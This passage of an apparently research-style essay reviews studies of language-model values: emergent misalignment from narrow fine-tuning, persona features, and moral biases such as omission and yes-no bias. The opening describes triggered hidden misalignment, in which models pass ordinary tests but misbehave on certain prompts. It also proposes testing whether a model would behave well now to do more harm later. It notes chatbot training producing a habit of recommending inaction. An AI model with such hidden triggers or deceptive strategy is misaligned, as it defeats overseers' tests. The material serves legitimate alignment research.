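It is also uncertain how easily the disposition can be removed. Wang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* reports an even faster recovery in a Qwen model, after 40 examples of safe financial advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that further training on good examples, mixing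 them in from the start, and changing the instructions used in training could each hide the misalignment. The models passed ordinary tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained certain triggers. Such a model has a broad disposition and a condition for showing it, which together take longer to describe than the disposition alone.

### Whether a persona is a simple goal

The leading explanation of emergent misalignment involves personas, which are characters whose manner a model can adopt. Wang and colleagues broke a model's internal activity into millions of features and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, and several others responded to sarcasm. They suggest that a model learns such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning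 on bad advice strengthens a character who would give it, along with that character's other habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features in four open models to web documents about villains and domination.

The network shifts toward a character it already represents because that is an easy way to fit the examples. This route to a broad disposition has no obvious parallel in the doctor's queue, which saves the doctor effort. Ngo could reasonably cite it as evidence that training can favor a broad solution over a narrow one even when the network has unused capacity. If a simple, far-reaching goal were equally easy to reach, training might favor that too.

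But a persona with a short name can still be complicated. A villain, for example, can be greedy, vain, cruel and fond of sarcasm. Betley and colleagues describe the misbehavior they found as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned wanting control or violating privacy, whereas those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful recommendations. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on a standard test of misalignment. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of eight behaviors, most often deception.

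Carlsmith describes a goal as a pointer. On that picture, if a network already has the concept of a villain, a short label could select it, and the new disposition would in that sense be simple. But the label would select a style of answering, whereas an ultimate value is something an agent tries to bring about. To find out whether a misaligned model has an ultimate value, researchers could block its usual way of doing harm and see whether it finds another, or offer it a chance to do more harm later by behaving well now. A model with a single harmful goal should accept that offer, while one that only talks like a villain might insult the user and lose the chance.

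## Moral judgments and values observed in trained language models

Researchers can also give trained models and people the same moral problems and compare their answers. The clinic experiment by Wu and colleagues did this with 200 volunteers and three language models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B, which are now several generations old.

Half of the volunteers judged the doctor's queue. The other half read about a stranger who offers Hank money to paint ten of Hank's neighbors' front doors blue. The offer was $50,000 in the low-stakes version and $5 million in the high-stakes version. Refusing follows the usual rule about other people's property, while accepting depends on what the neighbors would agree to.

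The table shows how acceptable each choice seemed on average, from 1 to 7, at low and then high stakes.

| | Treat the first in line | Treat someone else first | Turn the stranger away | Accept the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6 → 4.0 | 4.2 → 5.4 | 6.4 → 5.9 | 4.4 → 5.3 |
| GPT-4 | 7.0 → 6.5 | 3.4 → 4.8 | 7.0 → 7.0 | 3.3 → 3.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 → 5.0 | 5.4 → 6.0 | 5.8 → 5.4 | 4.9 → 5.3 |
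| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.0 → 2.1 | 6.5 → 6.3 | 5.0 → 5.0 | 3.5 → 5.1 |

People moved away from the rule in both stories when more was at stake, as resource rationality predicts. GPT-4's ratings mostly moved the same way. But when the researchers asked who the doctor should treat first, GPT-4 always named the first person in line, whatever the stakes, while Mixtral always named a sicker patient. GPT-3.5's ratings of the clinic mean little, because it gave a usable number in at most a third of its attempts. With $5 million on offer, many people thought Hank should give his neighbors about half, while GPT-4 usually suggested a small compensation and Mixtral almost always suggested giving them nothing.

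GPT-4 had probably learned from human writing that people mind queue-jumping less in an emergency, though Wu and colleagues leave open how training passes on such patterns. GPT-4's ratings look like those of a mind that saves effort when little is at stake, but it had no way to think harder about the sicker patients. The researchers told the models to answer with a single number, and a model does about the same amount of computation for each token it writes.

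### Doing nothing and saying no

Newer models have been given many more moral tests, and the best-known result concerns omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than the same harm caused by doing nothing. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the responses of several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans to 22 realistic dilemmas. The models favored inaction more strongly than people did when cost-benefit reasoning conflicted with a moral rule, and they were more altruistic when self-interest conflicted with the common good. Unlike people, most models also leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

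Like the doctor's queue, the short rule "when in doubt, do nothing" saves the trouble of comparing outcomes. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models follow this rule, using 218 scenarios with two versions each. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend will kill it to end its suffering if the driver says so. In the other version, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. Someone who judges by what happens to the deer should speak up in one version and stay silent in the other. A model that recommends doing nothing in both has omission bias.

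Eight models did this in 6% to 55% of scenarios, averaging about 30%. Five others, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, ranged from 6% to 25%. The scenarios were harder than most because Lee and colleagues kept only those where an AI model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. In random samples from the full pool, the eight models averaged about 17%.

A weakness of the test is that doing nothing always means answering "no", so a model that answered "no" to every question would seem to have complete omission bias, whatever its moral judgments.

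Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, shows how much this can matter. Huang asked ten frontier models whether they approved of an act, and separately whether they opposed it, and then calculated

*chance of favoring the act when "yes" favors it − chance of favoring the act when "no" favors it*

A model that always says "no" scores −1, and one that answers both questions consistently scores 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged −0.91 without reasoning, so a single yes-or-no answer was very weak evidence of its judgment. About −0.70 of this came from a preference for the word "no", and the rest from a preference for whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08, but it had a different bias that this score doesn't measure. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and varied their meanings, the model still tended to pick whichever label meant "yes".

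Despite these quirks, the models' judgments were fairly consistent. Huang also had them rate each option on a scale and give a free-text decision, which a second model classified. The two methods agreed closely, with a median correlation of 0.87. A model can therefore follow a very simple rule when choosing between "yes" and "no" even if its judgment of the case is detailed.

### Longer reasoning before a verdict

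Researchers can turn a model's written reasoning on or off, which is roughly like giving people time to think or a deadline. If models used short moral rules to save computation, more reasoning should consistently move them away from those rules.

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five models with reasoning on and off (or, for Gemini, at low and minimal settings). Each model also labeled its own answer as utilitarian, deontological or one of four other options.

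| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Reasoning changed few verdicts, and some of those changes may be noise. Madur asked each question three times, and even with the same settings a model's verdict differed between attempts on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. Reasoning also didn't shift the models' labels in a consistent direction. DeepSeek labelled itself utilitarian slightly more often, GPT-5.5 used both main labels slightly more often, and the other three models hardly changed. None of these shifts was statistically reliable.

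Reasoning may have helped with harder cases. On the 21 scenarios where the models disagreed without it, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. But reasoning also made the models disagree on four of the other 79 scenarios, and Madur made so many comparisons that the improvement could be due to chance.

Raising a model's reasoning-token limit doesn't guarantee that it reasons more. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) let models use up to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 reasoning tokens on management decisions that tested six biases unrelated to morality. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens on average whatever the limit, and Claude Haiku 4.5 used between 437 and 620. No model became reliably less biased as the number of tokens it actually used increased.

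What a model reasons about may matter more than how long it reasons, as Ng and colleagues found with people. Lee and colleagues tried four prompts that all made models write more before their final answer. Omission bias fell on average when models reasoned step by step or first stated a general moral principle. It rose when they gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, or when they imagined the version in which the default was reversed. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model that commits to inaction early then rationalizes it. The two prompts that reduced the bias also led models to recommend acting in both versions more often, which is just as inconsistent.

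Reasoning can reduce some answer-format biases. In Huang's tests, it reduced the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5's yes-no bias by 0.70, and GPT-5.6-Luna's preference for affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at the highest reasoning setting. Extra computation improves some models' answers, but these experiments give little evidence that it stops them from relying on moral rules.

### Rules without the limits that produced them

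It is hard to infer a model's capacity from its moral heuristics, mainly because the model may have imitated them from its training text, and human shortcuts are hard to keep out of that text. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* notes that developers can reduce a social bias by balancing their data, whereas cognitive biases pervade language itself. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* cites earlier evidence that language models pick up moral biases that reflect existing social norms.

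Models can also exaggerate what they learn. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, gave people and two early GPT-3.5 models dilemmas involving personal harm, like the footbridge, and impersonal harm, like the switch. The models had presumably never felt the emotional reaction that Greene thinks explains people's answers, but they distinguished between the two kinds of dilemma much more sharply than people did. Measured against the usual spread of answers, the difference was 0.69 for people, 2.23 for the older model and 12.11 for the newer one. The last figure is probably so large partly because one model's answers vary less than those of 30 people. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports a similar exaggeration outside morality, with GPT-4o relying on faces even more than people do when judging competence.

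Chatbot training seems to give language models some moral biases that they don't inherit from text. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of its biases. Only the version fine-tuned as a chatbot had a strong omission bias and a strong yes-no bias. The version trained only to predict text and the version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments had neither. Chatbot training changes a model's parameters without reducing their number, so a shortage of parameters can't explain the difference. Perhaps the people who rate a chatbot's answers prefer cautious advice, and training turns this preference into a general habit of recommending inaction.

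Kraishan's results also fit poorly with simple imitation, which should have produced the same kinds of errors that humans make. Of the six biases, only anchoring, the shift of an estimate toward an irrelevant number, went in the same direction as in humans. Four of the other five leaned the opposite way in all seven models, although each was tested with only five items and the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing.

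### Do smaller models have simpler values?

Comparing models of different sizes is a better test of the capacity explanation. If a shortage of parameters made values simpler, the smallest models should have the simplest and most unified values.

Some of the omission-bias results seem to support this. Lee and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. In each family, the smaller model more often recommended doing nothing in both versions.

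| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55.0% (12 billion parameters) | 29.8% (27 billion) |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.1% (8 billion) | 11.0% (70 billion) |
| Qwen3.5 | 27.4% (9 billion) | 16.5% (27 billion) |

Even the smallest of these models has ample room for a moral code with many exceptions. Smaller models are more likely to have trouble noticing that "no" leads to opposite results in the two versions. That limit on their reasoning would affect how they decide without simplifying what they value. Lee and colleagues also caution that models within a family may differ in training as well as size. Among the frontier models Huang tested, neither size nor release date predicted which biases a model had.

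Larger models seem to judge more like people in some respects. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested 52 models on dilemmas about self-driving cars. The proprietary models and the open models with more than 10 billion parameters came relatively close to human judgments, for example in preferring to save more lives, though newer versions of a model weren't always closer. If larger models do reproduce human preferences more faithfully, they would also reproduce whatever complexity those preferences have.

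The most direct evidence on unified values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They then measured how often each model's preferences formed cycles, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a vacation, and a vacation to a parrot. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

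Larger models also had firmer preferences, and a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes, fitted their choices better. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. The capacity explanation predicts the opposite if unified values are the simple ones.

However, coherent values can be extremely complicated. "Prefer whichever outcome saves more lives" ranks many outcomes coherently and takes one line to state. But a list that puts all 500 outcomes in an arbitrary order is just as coherent, since it contains no cycles. The number of bits needed to specify such a list is

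*log₂(500 × 499 × 498 × … × 1) ≈ 3,767*

At 3.6 bits per parameter, this would take about 1,050 parameters, so even a small network has room for a coherent set of preferences with no simple principle behind it.

Incoherent choices can also come from a simple rule, such as "always choose Option A". Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders so that this habit would count as indifference instead of a real preference. The smaller models may therefore look indifferent partly because labels influence them more, and some of the improvement with size may come from greater resistance to such distractions. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral answers, and concluded that earlier findings about those judgments can't be upheld.

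The trend fits Ngo's view that capable minds resolve conflicts between their values, but resolving conflicts needn't make the values simpler. To test for simplicity, researchers could try to predict each model's 500 utilities from a short formula, such as one that counts only lives, money and freedom. If the formula predicted the utilities of larger models more accurately, their values would be getting simpler as well as more coherent.

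### Values expressed in conversation

Questionnaires contain only the choices that researchers thought to include. Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025) instead examined hundreds of thousands of real conversations with its Claude models and identified 3,307 values that the models expressed. Some, such as transparency, appeared in many kinds of conversation, while others depended on the subject. Claude tended to express "healthy boundaries" when people asked for relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events.

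A model could express all 3,307 values on the list and still have one simple aim, though the list hardly suggests it. A doctor who cared only about patients' health might still praise honesty, punctuality and thrift, because each helps patients in some way. Similarly, a model whose only aim was users' approval would talk about accuracy to historians and boundaries to unhappy couples. Differences between the conversations could explain much of the variety in the list.

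Asking a model what it values has problems too. In Madur's experiment, turning on reasoning changed models' ethical labels more often than their verdicts, so the labels can't have been a complete account of what produced the verdicts. The labels matched the moral vocabulary in the models' visible reasoning at least 90% of the time for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, but only 58% of the time for GPT-5.5, and fewer than half of GPT-5.5's reasoning summaries contained enough of that vocabulary to check.

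Some models also act against their own stated judgment. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied two of them, OLMo-3-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Asking the models to think about what was at stake before acting moved their choices back toward what they had said was right. Restating the situation in detail, with the same limit of 512 tokens, helped less. Llama finished its reasoning within that limit in 90% of attempts and OLMo in only 8%, so OLMo improved even though it usually had to decide before finishing.
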